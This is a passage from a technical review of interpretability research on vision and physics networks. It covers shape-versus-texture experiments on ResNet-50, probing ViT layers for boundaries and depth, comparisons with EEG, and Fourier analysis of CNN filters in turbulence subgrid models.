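If the background matters, removing it should change the same network's answers. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, edited the conflict pictures and gave each version to the same ImageNet-trained ResNet-50.

| Pictures | Shape share of scored answers | Answers matching either cue |
|---|---|---|
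| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% |
| White background | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| White background, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% |
| White background, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% |

Wolff and Wolff shrank the objects because texture covers an area, while shape information lies mainly along edges. Halving an object's width and height leaves a quarter of its textured area but half the length of its outline. The results fit this reasoning, although at the smallest size more than half of the answers matched neither the texture nor the shape.

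A white background doesn't give a neutral test either, because it makes the outline stand out more. Neither the 66% nor the 21% is the network's true preference. The same trained network can appear to favour texture or shape depending on how much of each the picture contains.

Wolff and Wolff also trained small networks on artificial pictures where they could control how many pixels each feature covered. Each category paired two simple features, such as a plus sign and a blue circle. After training, they mixed features from different categories. The networks generally classified these pictures by whichever feature covered more pixels, whether it was a shape, a texture or a colour. Swapping the sizes of the largest and smallest features reversed the preferences. When the features were similar in size, no type had a consistent advantage.

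Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, faded the background in steps and used a test modelled on experiments with children. They compared each picture with two others, one with the same shape and one with the same texture, to see which produced more similar activations in the network's second-to-last layer. For ResNet-50, the shape match was more similar in 2% of trials with the full background and in slightly more than half with a white one.

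A preference for shape in this test does not necessarily come from training. Even a ResNet-50 with random weights favoured shape strongly, probably because the two pictures with the same shape covered the same pixels. With unfamiliar shapes placed at random positions, the untrained network fell to about chance, while the trained one made more shape matches. This difference is better evidence that a network learns something about shape from training on ImageNet.

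### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped conflicts altogether. They removed one cue from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and altered them in four ways:

- **Global shape:** they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the tiles.
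- **Local shape:** they did the same with a 6 × 6 grid.
- **Texture:** they applied a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps strong edges.
- **Colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people classified the same photographs, this time by clicking category names instead of icons. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. The table gives accuracy as a share of accuracy on the unaltered images.

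| | Without global shape | Without local shape | Without texture | Without colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. The two versions of ResNet-50 have the same architecture, so the newer training must account for most of the difference between them. The newer network isn't necessarily one that recognises shape better, because some recent training methods cut patches out of images or paste them into others, which may only make a network less sensitive to seams. EfficientNet, a later convolutional network, did no better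 than the standard ResNet-50 on the 6 × 6 shuffle.

CLIP, a transformer trained to match images with captions, came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar effect. When a picture's shape and texture conflicted, standard models mostly classified it by texture, and adding language to the training moved them towards shape.

Shuffling also introduces artificial edges where the tiles meet. To test their effect, Burgert and colleagues drew the seams from a shuffled image onto the intact one. With a 4 × 4 grid, the standard ResNet-50 kept 81% of its accuracy with the seams alone and 55% with shuffling. With an 8 × 8 grid, the figures were 54% and 7%. The seams therefore account for at most about half of the loss.

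The rest is less clearly a loss of shape. The tiles of a 6 × 6 grid are about 37 pixels wide. About 61% of the 9 × 9 pixel windows in an image fall entirely within one tile, but only 2% of the 33 × 33 pixel windows do. Shuffling therefore disrupts almost every pattern 33 pixels wide, including coarse textures such as large spots or rows of bricks. The researchers checked that shuffling preserves texture, but their measures covered only local contrast and fine detail.

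The four changes also differ in strength. By the researchers' measures, the 6 × 6 shuffle left 18% of the shape information, while an almost identical version of their smoothing filter left 52% of the texture. A larger loss of accuracy after shuffling may just mean that shuffling removed more of the shape than smoothing removed of the texture.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) corrects for this by comparing image changes that make the categories about equally hard to separate. When matched this way, all five convolutional networks it tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from distorting the image grid, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape. However, blurring doesn't test texture alone, because it also damages edges. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it damaged them more than their preferred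 filter did.

### Preference and reliance

The experiments in the two main papers measure different things, although the papers' titles contradict each other. For example, a network might add 3 points to a category's score for a matching texture and 2 for a matching shape.

| Picture | Points for "cat" | Points for "elephant" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | 5 | 0 | Cat |
| Cat's shape, elephant's texture | 2 | 3 | Elephant |
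| Cat with the texture removed | 2 | 0 | Cat |

This network classifies by texture whenever texture and shape conflict, but it loses no accuracy when texture is removed, because shape alone is then enough to classify the image. ResNet-50's 22% in the conflict test is therefore compatible with its 80% without texture.

The photographs Burgert and colleagues chose are especially likely to contain such backup cues, because a network is most confident when several cues agree. When they tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include many similar breeds and species, the standard ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy without texture and 24% after the 6 × 6 shuffle.

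The example can't explain the large loss from shuffling, because the network in it would also classify a cat correctly by texture alone. Burgert and colleagues suggest that local shape explains both results, because the textures in the conflict pictures contained small shapes that the networks were using.

Geirhos and colleagues had compared texture with *global* shape, though, and the suppression results for those two are close. The standard ResNet-50 lost 20% of its accuracy without texture and 17% without global shape. Neither experiment suggests that the network depends heavily on an object's overall outline. The papers differ mainly on how to classify patterns a few dozen pixels wide, such as an eye with the fur around it, which would mostly count as texture in one paper and as local shape in the other.

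### Medical and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 in the same way on five datasets of medical images and five of satellite images. The medical networks lost less performance from shuffling than those trained on everyday photographs, but generally lost a lot when colour was removed, which matters in images of skin and stained tissue. Chest X-rays were the exception because they have no colour to remove. The satellite networks depended most on texture. Many of their categories, such as fields and residential areas, consist of repeated patterns and have no typical outline.

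Since the architecture and basic training method stayed the same, these differences must come largely from the images and the categories. Results varied within ImageNet, too. Shuffling had unusually little effect on the classification of zebras, spiders' webs and stone walls, as expected of things with a repeated pattern. Together with the restyling experiment, these results make it hard to argue that convolution itself imposes a fixed order of importance.

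### From parts to whole objects

For the usual hierarchy, whether the network uses the arrangement of the parts matters more than whether we call an eye a shape or a texture. Wheels, windows and doors form a car only when they are arranged in the right way. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested this by using an image generator to make sets of 16 square pieces that form one animal, such as a wolf, in one order and another, such as an elephant, in a different order.

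A network scores only if it recognises both pictures in a pair. With nine possible animals, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair in 81, or about 1.2%.

| Network | Pairs recognised |
|---|---|
| BagNets | 1.4–5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 16.7% |
| Vision transformer trained on category labels | 23.6% |
| SigLIP, a vision transformer trained with text | 77.8% |

The best networks approached human performance. ResNet-50 did better than the BagNets, so it makes limited use of arrangement. Training on restyled images had little or no effect on this score, even though it greatly increases the share of shape answers in conflict pictures. Much of that increase may come from ignoring texture rather than from combining parts into wholes.

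Doshi and colleagues also compared activations layer by layer. Even in the final layers of ResNet-50, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces had more similar activations than two wolves made from different pieces. In EVA-CLIP, another transformer trained with text, the two wolves became the more similar pair in the second half of the network. If ResNet-50 built whole animals from their parts in its last layers, we would expect a similar change there.

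The test may underestimate ResNet-50. The pictures imitate paintings, which are rare in its training data. A network that recognised 41% of single pictures would also get only about 17% of pairs right if its successes were independent. The pieces are arbitrary squares, so the test doesn't directly examine how networks combine meaningful parts, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge.

Still, the result fits the other evidence on standard ImageNet networks. BagNets classify most photographs without using the arrangement of their parts, and ResNet-50 keeps 83% of its accuracy when large image tiles are shuffled. These networks can contain units that depend on arrangement, such as InceptionV1's car unit, which responds to windows above wheels. But their classifications seem to depend more on which parts are present than on how they fit together. The last step, from parts to whole objects, is therefore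 the least secure part of the hierarchy as an explanation of how such networks classify, although other training methods can strengthen that step.

A more direct test would be to edit photographs of cars so that the wheels sit above the windows, then measure both the car unit's activation and the network's final classification. If the unit stopped responding but the network still classified the image as a car, the whole-object detector would exist but not be necessary for the classification.

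## Boundaries and distance in image transformers

In a convolutional network, receptive fields grow with depth, which favours small patterns in early layers whatever the network learns. Vision transformers don't have this constraint, so they are a better test of whether features still appear in a particular order. Researchers have also probed them for a simple physical property of a scene, the distance of each surface from the camera.

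### How patches exchange information

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer. Its smallest model, ViT-Base, has 12 layers. ViT-B/16, a version of this model, cuts a 224×224-pixel photograph into 196 patches of 16×16 pixels and converts each patch into a vector of 768 numbers. It adds a learned vector for each position, because the layers would otherwise have no information about where a patch came from. A separate summary vector collects information for the classification.

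In each layer, the patches exchange information through attention. The update for patch *i* is a weighted sum over all the patches and the summary vector:

$$u_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $v_j$ is a linear function of vector *j*, and the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The network computes these weights from the vectors, so they differ from image to image, unlike the fixed weights of a convolutional filter. The layer adds the update to the patch's existing vector, then applies a small network to each vector separately. Each layer of ViT-Base uses 12 sets of attention weights in parallel, called attention heads.

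A patch in one corner can give most of its attention weight to a patch in the opposite corner, so the theoretical receptive field covers the whole image from the first layer. A transformer can still develop something like the convolutional order from local to global features, but it has to learn that order in training. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that the lowest layers contained both heads that attended nearby and heads that attended across the image, while all heads in the highest layers attended widely. When they trained large transformers only on ImageNet rather than on about 300 million images, the lowest layers did not learn to attend nearby, and the networks classified less accurately.

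### Probing ViT-B/16 for boundaries and distance

In *From Edges to Depth*, where "depth" means distance from the camera, Sanghavi (2026) looked for such an order in a ViT-B/16 trained to sort photographs into about 21,000 categories. The training included no labels for boundaries or distances.

For boundaries, Sanghavi used 500 photographs in which several people had drawn contours. A patch counted as a boundary if any of its pixels lay on a contour that most of the people agreed on. For distance, Sanghavi used 1,449 indoor photographs and averaged the distance within each patch. A linear probe predicted each property from a single patch's vector. The table compares the trained network with an untrained copy. Layer 0 refers to the patch vectors before any attention.

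| Layer | Boundaries, average precision | Same, untrained | Distance, mean error | Same, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 1.127 m | 1.195 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 1.076 m | not given |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 0.875 m | 1.111 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 0.878 m | 1.094 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 0.875 m | 1.122 m |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 0.992 m | 1.091 m |

Random guessing gives an average precision of about 0.34 for boundaries. Untrained layers reach 0.60 just by mixing patches, so training adds at most 0.23. The untrained network also carries some information about distance, probably because the position vectors encode how high a patch is in the picture, and objects near the bottom of an indoor photograph are usually closer to the camera.

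Sanghavi places the peak for boundaries at layer 5 and the peak for distance at layer 8, and calls the gap a spatial hierarchy. Boundaries peak earlier because they depend on contrast between neighbouring patches, while distance depends on perspective, overlap and relative size across the whole scene.

### Does the gap amount to a hierarchy?

Distance errors at layers 5 and 8 differ by less than a millimetre, so distance can be predicted just as well at the layer where boundaries are predicted best. Sanghavi also trained a small nonlinear probe, which predicted distance best at layer 6 and boundaries best at layers 6 and 7. This removes the gap between them, although the paper describes the gap as consistent across both kinds of probe.

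The early layers give better evidence that boundaries become readable before distance. By layer 3, the linear probe for boundaries had made 96% of its total improvement, and the one for distance only 20%. By layer 4, the distance probe had made 95% of its improvement, with an error of 0.887 metres. Distance therefore seems to become readable about one layer after boundaries, rather than two or three. Even this comparison is rough, because the two probes used different photographs and different scores.

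This order is consistent with a ranking by spatial scale, but it doesn't show that the network uses boundaries to compute distance. A direct test would be to remove the boundary information at layer 3 and check whether distance becomes harder to read from layer 5.

*Understanding Geometric Representations in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers via Subspace Intervention* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) made a cleaner comparison by probing for three properties in the same indoor photographs. The study used a 24-layer version of DINOv2, a transformer that learns without labels by matching the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. The direction a surface faces was most readable at layer 18, its distance at layer 21 and the object's category at layer 24.

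Surface direction peaked earliest, although a ranking by derivation would put distance first, because the direction of a surface follows from how distance changes across it. Direction also peaked earliest in the two other transformers that Zhou and colleagues tested, but the peaks for distance and category were not clearly separated in those models. The results fit an order from local to global better than one from basic quantities to derived ones.

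### The decline at the end

In Sanghavi's network, both properties were harder to read at layer 12. Boundary precision fell almost to the level of the untrained network, while distance kept about 40% of its layer 8 advantage over that network. Sanghavi suggests that the last layers specialise in classification and discard spatial detail.

A simpler explanation for the decline at layer 12, the last layer, is that the classifier uses only the summary vector. The patch vectors leaving that layer don't affect the prediction, so training doesn't directly push them to keep any information. Their decline is therefore weak evidence about what the classification needs. This can't explain the small fall in boundary precision by layer 8, because later layers still use those patch vectors.

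Specialisation for the training task may matter more generally. *Perception Encoder* (2025) compared the layers of three large transformers, one trained to write captions, one to match images with captions, and DINOv2. Performance on many tasks peaked in the middle layers and fell towards the end, but the fall was smaller for tasks that resembled the model's training.

However, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination*, found no such decline in DINOv3-L, a successor to DINOv2, where distance became more predictable all the way to the last layer. Their test was lenient, because they fitted a separate regression with 1,024 predictors to each photograph. But a second measure showed the same trend. In deeper layers, the similarity between two photographs' activations corresponded more closely to the similarity between their distance maps.

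### Removing the direction a probe reads

Sanghavi next tested whether information about distance lies along a single direction. If $\hat{w}$ is the direction of the probe's weights, scaled to length 1, the ablation removes that component from each patch's vector *h*:

$$h' = h - (h\cdot\hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

This raised the probe's error by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. Removing random directions generally changed it by less than 1%, though the average change was 9% at layer 0 and 2% at layer 6. Sanghavi concludes that the distance signal is concentrated in one direction.

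The experiment can't establish this. A linear probe predicts $w \cdot h + b$, and the ablation makes $w \cdot h'$ zero, so the probe gives the same answer, *b*, for every patch in every photograph. Its error would rise even if other directions carried the same information, as in this made-up example with two activations per patch:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| True distance | 3 m | 5 m |
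| Activations | (1, 1) | (3, 3) |
| Probe: first activation plus 2 | 3 m | 5 m |
| Activations after ablation | (0, 1) | (0, 3) |
| Same probe | 2 m | 2 m |
| New probe: second activation plus 2 | 3 m | 5 m |

The random directions are a weak control, because in a space of 768 dimensions a random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the probe's. A better test would be to train a new probe after the ablation. Sanghavi acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the probe relies on the direction. The study didn't measure how the ablation affected the network's classifications, so it is still unknown whether the network uses distance to classify photographs.

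Zhou and colleagues' probe sorted distances into 256 ranges, so it could read many directions. In the first 11 layers of DINOv2, the eight most important directions worked nearly as well as all of them. Later layers required more, but 64 were enough at almost every depth. This suggests that distance occupies a small subspace, although a probe with 256 outputs may need more directions than the model uses to represent distance.

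Sanghavi also used activation patching, which changes what the later layers receive. In 20 pairs of photographs, Sanghavi replaced the first photograph's component along the probe's direction with the second's, then measured how far the later layers' probes shifted towards the second photograph's distances. After a patch at layer 8, 76% of the effect remained at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12. After a patch at layer 1, only 12% remained at layer 2.

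Sanghavi infers that each layer partly recomputes distance. But each layer has its own probe. If the layer 9 probe reads a slightly different direction from the layer 8 probe, the effect will seem to shrink even if the network passes the swapped component on unchanged.

### Labelling 6,600 features by hand

Probes test only for properties that researchers choose in advance. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead describes what people saw in features that sparse autoencoders extracted from three transformers: a ViT trained on category labels, CLIP and DINOv2. The researchers labelled 200 features per layer, about 6,600 in total, and sorted them into groups such as colour, line, texture and object.

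Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects became more common in later ones. The pattern was similar in all three models, so it does not depend on training with category labels. The early features also reflected the patch grid. One detector for L-shaped corners responded only when the whole corner fell within a single patch.

Middle-layer features were the hardest to interpret. In a separate blind test, the researchers and 16 non-experts rated whether features had a clear meaning, and they generally gave lower ratings to features in the middle layers than to those in early or late ones. Some of the difficult features responded to the space between two objects or to vanishing points, where parallel lines seem to meet. Both are cues to the layout of a scene. In Sanghavi's ViT, distance was also most readable in the middle layers, but the connection is only suggestive because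 nobody has tested whether these features carry information about distance.

The study also used gradients to estimate how changing one feature would affect others. In one example, contrast features led to a line detector and then to curve detectors, much as in InceptionV1. For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, the most influential features represented green in layers 0 to 5, a round shape from layer 6 and this variety of apple from layer 9.

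A "freight car" feature drew on features for containers, wheels and graffiti. The researchers tested whether the network used such misleading cues by removing one from each of seven categories. Overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, but the network became better at telling real members of a category from images that contained only the misleading cue. Its score on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is direct evidence that the classifier used these features. Sanghavi's experiments do not provide direct evidence of this kind for distance.

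### Comparison with brain recordings

Sanghavi compares the order of boundaries and distance to the progression from early to later areas of the primate visual cortex. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compares network layers directly with human brain activity, using EEG, which records electrical signals from the scalp. For every layer of six convolutional networks and two transformers, the researchers fitted a regression to predict the EEG signal from the layer's activations. The recordings came from ten people, who viewed 16,540 photographs used to fit the regressions and another 200 used to test them. The table shows the highest correlation between predicted and recorded signals for some of these networks.

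| Model | Best single layer | All layers together |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.654 | 0.677 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.653 | 0.670 |
| MoCo-v1 (ResNet-50 trained without labels) | 0.646 | 0.673 |
| CLIP with a ResNet-50 | 0.638 | 0.659 |
| CLIP with a transformer, all patches | 0.629 | 0.640 |
| DINOv2, all patches | 0.660 | 0.656 |
| DINOv2, summary vector only | 0.448 | 0.477 |

The two families were similar in their early layers, where both matched the EEG best. The match weakened towards the end of the convolutional networks, but the later transformer layers continued to predict the signal fairly well, especially more than 200 milliseconds after the photograph appeared. The paper shows this gap in plots but does not quantify it. Convolutional networks still had slightly higher scores when the researchers combined all layers.

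Baghel and colleagues suggest that training for classification compresses useful information out of the deeper convolutional layers. But the match also weakened in MoCo-v1 and CLIP's ResNet-50, which were not trained on category labels. The researchers also attribute the gap to architecture. However, the scores they use to compare matched models combine all layers and peak at about 110 milliseconds, so these scores mostly reflect the early response, where the model families have similar results.

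The transformers' high scores also depend on keeping every patch separate. Averaging the patches reduced DINOv2's combined score from 0.656 to 0.505. The last layers of the convolutional networks have discarded most information about position, so part of the gap between the two kinds of network may come from the position information that the transformer features retain. The study didn't test boundaries or distance separately, so it doesn't show whether the brain processes them in the order Sanghavi proposes.

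## Convolutional networks trained on turbulent flow

Turbulent flow is the closest physical counterpart to the image studies because researchers train the same kind of convolutional network on flow maps. Physicists have also named structures in these flows, such as vortices and shear layers, so we can test whether the network's units detect them.

### Why a coarse simulation needs a correction

A turbulent flow contains irregular eddies of many sizes. Turbulence occurs at high Reynolds numbers. The Reynolds number is the flow's speed times its size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. *Neural Network Complexity of Chaos and Turbulence* (Whittaker, Janik and Oz, 2023) puts fully developed turbulence at Reynolds numbers of about 1,000 and above. In three dimensions, large eddies break up into smaller ones. In two dimensions, energy can also pass from small eddies to large ones.

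Resolving every eddy requires a very fine grid, so climate and engineering models use coarser grids and estimate the effect of the eddies they miss. This is called subgrid modelling. The missing eddies matter because the equations of motion multiply flow quantities together, and the average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages. Suppose each coarse cell covers two fine ones:

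| Fine velocities | Coarse velocity | Square of the coarse velocity | Average of the fine squares | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 1, 5 | 3 | 9 | 13 | −4 |

Both cells have the same coarse velocity, but only the second needs a correction. A cell's own value isn't enough to tell whether it needs one, though the pattern of values around it may help. A convolutional network can learn to predict the correction from that pattern.

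Subel, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the physics of transfer learning a data-driven subgrid-scale closure*, trained such networks on two-dimensional flows. The inputs are the vorticity *ω*, which measures how fast the fluid rotates at each point, and the streamfunction *ψ*, whose contours follow the direction of flow. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the term for how the flow carries vorticity along, and a bar means averaging onto the coarse grid, the network predicts

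$$\Pi = \mathcal{N}(\bar\omega, \bar\psi) - \overline{\mathcal{N}(\omega, \psi)}$$

The correct answers come from simulations with 512 to 2,048 grid points per side, averaged down to 128.

### What a filter does to waves

Subel and colleagues found that the weights of individual filters looked meaningless, so they examined the weights with a Fourier transform, which describes any row of values as a sum of waves. A wave's wavenumber is the number of times it repeats across the grid. On a grid 128 points wide, a wave with wavenumber 4 is 32 points long, and one with wavenumber 64 is two points long, the shortest the grid can represent.

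Convolution rescales each wave separately. Take the wave cos(*θx*), where *θ* is the angle it advances from one grid point to the next. The averaging filter (¼, ½, ¼) gives

$$\tfrac14\cos\theta(x-1) + \tfrac12\cos\theta x + \tfrac14\cos\theta(x+1) = \frac{1+\cos\theta}{2}\,\cos\theta x$$

The output is the same wave, multiplied by (1 + cos *θ*)/2. For the difference filter (−¼, ½, −¼), the same steps give a factor of (1 − cos *θ*)/2. A third filter, (−½, 0, ½), subtracts half the left neighbour from half the right one. It shifts the wave by a quarter of its length and multiplies its height by sin *θ*.

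| Length of the wave (points) | Constant | 12 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (¼, ½, ¼) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difference (−¼, ½, −¼) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Right minus left (−½, 0, ½) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 |

The averaging filter is low-pass, because it keeps long waves and removes short ones. The difference filter is high-pass, and the third is band-pass. In two dimensions, a filter that mainly passes waves of one length and orientation is called a Gabor filter. The edge filters in the first layer of image classifiers are roughly Gabor filters.

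A low-pass filter passes waves much longer than the filter. For example, a filter with three weights can pass a wave 100 points long almost unchanged. A unit with a small receptive field can therefore still receive large-scale information, although the small field limits the patterns it can recognise.

The rectifier makes filters in deeper layers harder to interpret because it creates new waves. It turns the row 1 −1 1 −1 into 1 0 1 0, which is a constant of ½ plus a weaker alternation. A low-pass filter in a deep layer would pass that constant, although it came from the shortest possible wave in the input. We therefore can't tell from a deep filter's type which eddies in the flow it responds to.

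### Moving a network to a different flow

Subel and colleagues' network has 11 convolutional layers and no pooling. The ten hidden layers have 64 units each. A 5 × 5 grid of weights, called a kernel, connects each unit to every unit in the previous layer, so there are 4,096 kernels between consecutive hidden layers. By the formula for receptive fields, each output depends on a region of the input 45 points wide.

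The researchers trained the network on 2,000 samples from one flow, the base flow, and then used transfer learning to adapt it to a different target flow. They froze most of the layers and retrained the others on only 200 samples from the target flow. They tried retraining every combination of one, two or three hidden layers, for three pairs of flows.

| Case | Base flow | Target flow | Worst single layer to retrain |
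|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No driving force, Reynolds number 32,000 | Driven, 10,000 | 10 |
| 2 | Driven, Reynolds number 1,000 | Driven, 100,000 | 7 |
| 3 | Driven at wavenumber 25 | Driven at wavenumber 4 | 10 |

People who adapt image networks usually retrain the last layers, on the reasoning that features change from general in the first layer to specific in the last. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014) set out and tested this idea. In the flow networks, however, layer 2 was the best single layer to retrain in all three cases.

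The researchers judged success by correlating the predicted correction with the true one, and by running coarse simulations with the network to check whether they had the right amount of energy at each wavenumber. In Case 1, retraining layer 10 gave simulations as poor as no retraining at all. Retraining layer 2 removed most of the error, and retraining layers 2 and 5 together removed the rest. In Case 3, retraining layer 10 gave the lowest correlation, but the simulation still had nearly the right energy.

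To explain the difference, Subel and colleagues examined the kernels' Fourier transforms. Before retraining, the kernels were a mixture of low-, band- and high-pass filters. The published version, *Explaining the physics of transfer learning in data-driven turbulence modeling* (2023), also lists Gabor filters. Retraining substantially changed only a few kernels. In layer 2, the most-changed kernels had been nearly inactive and mostly became clear low-pass filters. In layer 10, the most-changed kernels mostly became irregular filters, some band- or high-pass.

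In one example, a new low-pass kernel in layer 2 changed the activations of layer 10 only at low wavenumbers, up to about 20. A new high-pass kernel in layer 10 changed them mainly at high wavenumbers. Subel and colleagues conclude that retraining layer 10 is ineffective because the layer doesn't learn the low-pass filters needed to correct the large-scale part of the output. They also shifted the weights of shallow and deep layers in random directions and measured the error on the target flow. The error varied more smoothly and stayed much lower for the shallow layers, which suggests that they are easier to retrain.

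This explanation fits the correlations better than it fits the simulations. In Case 3, the true correction differed between the two flows only at large scales. Retraining layer 10 left the large-scale activations almost unchanged, yet the simulation worked. In Case 2, the flows differed mostly at smaller scales, which deeper layers could also learn, but layer 2 was still the best layer to retrain. Subel and colleagues acknowledge that there is no complete theory of which layers learn which scales, and that their findings are probably specific to these flows and this network.

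The results may not contradict the practice with image networks. An image network adapted to new categories must produce new outputs, so its last layers have to change. The flow network still predicts the same quantity, but from inputs with different statistics. The experiment also shows where a small change most easily corrects the network, which may not be where the network represents large eddies.

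### The same filters in other flows

In *Fourier analysis of the physics of transfer learning for data-driven subgrid-scale models*, Darman, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) extended the analysis to a simulated ocean with an upper and a lower level of water. Their nine-layer network predicts the subgrid correction at both levels from the coarse velocities. They used four flows, two with eddies that had no preferred direction and two with jets, which are long currents that all run the same way.

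After training on any of the four flows, the kernels in the second layer fell into low-pass, Gabor and high-pass groups. Darman and colleagues conclude that filter types alone don't distinguish one physical system from another.

The strength of the filters mattered more. When a network trained on one of the eddy flows received data from another flow, its activations were too weak from the early layers onwards, and so was its output. Retraining the second layer with 2% or 10% of the usual data reduced this error. Kernels that kept their strongest wavenumber became stronger overall, and many of the others shifted towards longer waves. Darman and colleagues retrained and analysed only the second layer, so their study doesn't test whether retraining deeper layers would have worked as well or whether those layers contain different filters.

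Pahlavan, Hassanzadeh and Alexander (2023), in *Explainable Offline-Online Training of Neural Networks for Parameterizations*, found a similar mixture in a network for a different problem. The 12-layer network receives the wind speed at 37 heights and predicts the force that small atmospheric waves called gravity waves exert on the wind at each height. Pahlavan et al. sorted the kernels by the wavenumber each one passes most strongly. About 45% most strongly passed either a constant signal or the shortest possible wave, and the pattern was similar across layers.

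Pahlavan and colleagues suggest that the low-pass filters capture the effect of the whole wind profile below a given height, while the high-pass filters capture the local wind. This is plausible because gravity waves depend on both, but the team didn't remove either type of filter to test it.

The 45% figure also needs a comparison with random kernels. A kernel with two weights, *a* and *b*, has a squared response of $a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta$, which is always largest either for a constant or for the shortest wave. Kernels with five weights, like those in this network, can peak in between, but random ones still tend to peak at one of the two extremes. The changes during training are better evidence. A network trained on 18 months of data had different proportions of filters from one trained on 100 years, and retraining brought the proportions closer together.

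### Vortices in a wake network

Unlike the studies so far, which describe filters, Lee and You (2019) looked at activations in *Mechanisms of a Convolutional Neural Network System for Learning Three-dimensional Unsteady Wake*, as Zeiler and Fergus did for photographs. A wake is the disturbed flow behind an object, in this case a cylinder. Their system predicts the velocity and pressure at the next moment from four earlier moments. They trained it at Reynolds numbers from 300 to 2,000 and tested it at 400 and 3,900.

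For each test flow, they plotted the activations of the units with the strongest overall response. The plots already resembled vortices coming off the cylinder and the thin shear layers in the wake after the first convolution, and the structures looked clearer after the fifth. A given unit showed similar types of structure in both test flows, with finer detail at the higher Reynolds number.

A single convolution can compute vorticity. In two dimensions, vorticity is the horizontal change in vertical velocity minus the vertical change in horizontal velocity, so the right-minus-left filter and its vertical counterpart can calculate it. If these units represent vorticity, its early appearance fits the ranking by derivation, since vorticity follows directly from velocity. But Lee and You judged the similarity by eye and didn't compare the plots with those of an untrained network. A map of a wake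 already contains vortices, which would often remain visible after a random filter blurred or sharpened the map.

Lee and You also fed the network one input variable at a time, with the others set to zero. After the first convolution, many units depended mostly on the velocity along the stream. In deeper layers, the three velocity components and the pressure contributed about equally to most units. This could mean that deeper features combine all the variables, but repeated mixing with random weights would also even out the contributions. The contributions of the four earlier moments became similar in the middle layers, but the most recent moment contributed most in the last hidden layer, which random mixing would probably not produce.

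Many units were near-duplicates. Lee and You used their similarity to design a system with 85% fewer weights, and it predicted nearly identical wake profiles. Counting the units that resemble a vortex would therefore overstate the number of different features.

### Do the filters form a hierarchy?

Low-, band- and high-pass filters separate a map's features by spatial scale. The filter types are similar across layers and flows, so they don't form a hierarchy of physical features. Such a hierarchy could still exist, because image networks have feature hierarchies even though they use much the same spatial filters at nearly every depth.

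Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, trained an 11-layer network on ImageNet and calculated the few patterns that account for most of the variation among each layer's kernels. The first layer's patterns were distinct, but those of all later layers were nearly the same. These shared patterns also appeared with other filter sizes, with other sets of photographs and even after training with random labels.

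Guth and Ménard then fixed the spatial filters before training, using five of these patterns and their negatives in every layer. Training adjusted only the weights that combine units at the same position, but the network kept most of its accuracy. They also cite earlier work in which networks did similarly well with fixed random spatial filters. *Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (2025) reports that a reduced version of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, was almost as accurate on ImageNet with only eight smoothing and difference filters as with filters learned from scratch.

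Image networks still contain units for curves, wheels and dogs, so these units must differ mostly in which earlier units they combine. The second layer of InceptionV1 is an extreme case because its filters have no spatial pattern.

Each unit after the first layer adds up the results of 64 kernels, so studying flow networks one kernel at a time doesn't show how the kernels combine. Two units with similar kernels can respond to different things if the kernels are applied to different inputs. To test for a hierarchy, researchers would have to trace the weights between units, as the Circuits researchers did.

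### Recognising turbulence without its eddies

Whittaker and colleagues tested how much a network gains from features that cover larger areas. They trained ResNet-18 to distinguish pictures of turbulent flow from other pictures, including chaotic flow, artificial noise, and photographs of cats and dogs. The pictures of chaotic flow came from the same simulations as the turbulent ones, before the energy had spread across scales in the way typical of turbulence.

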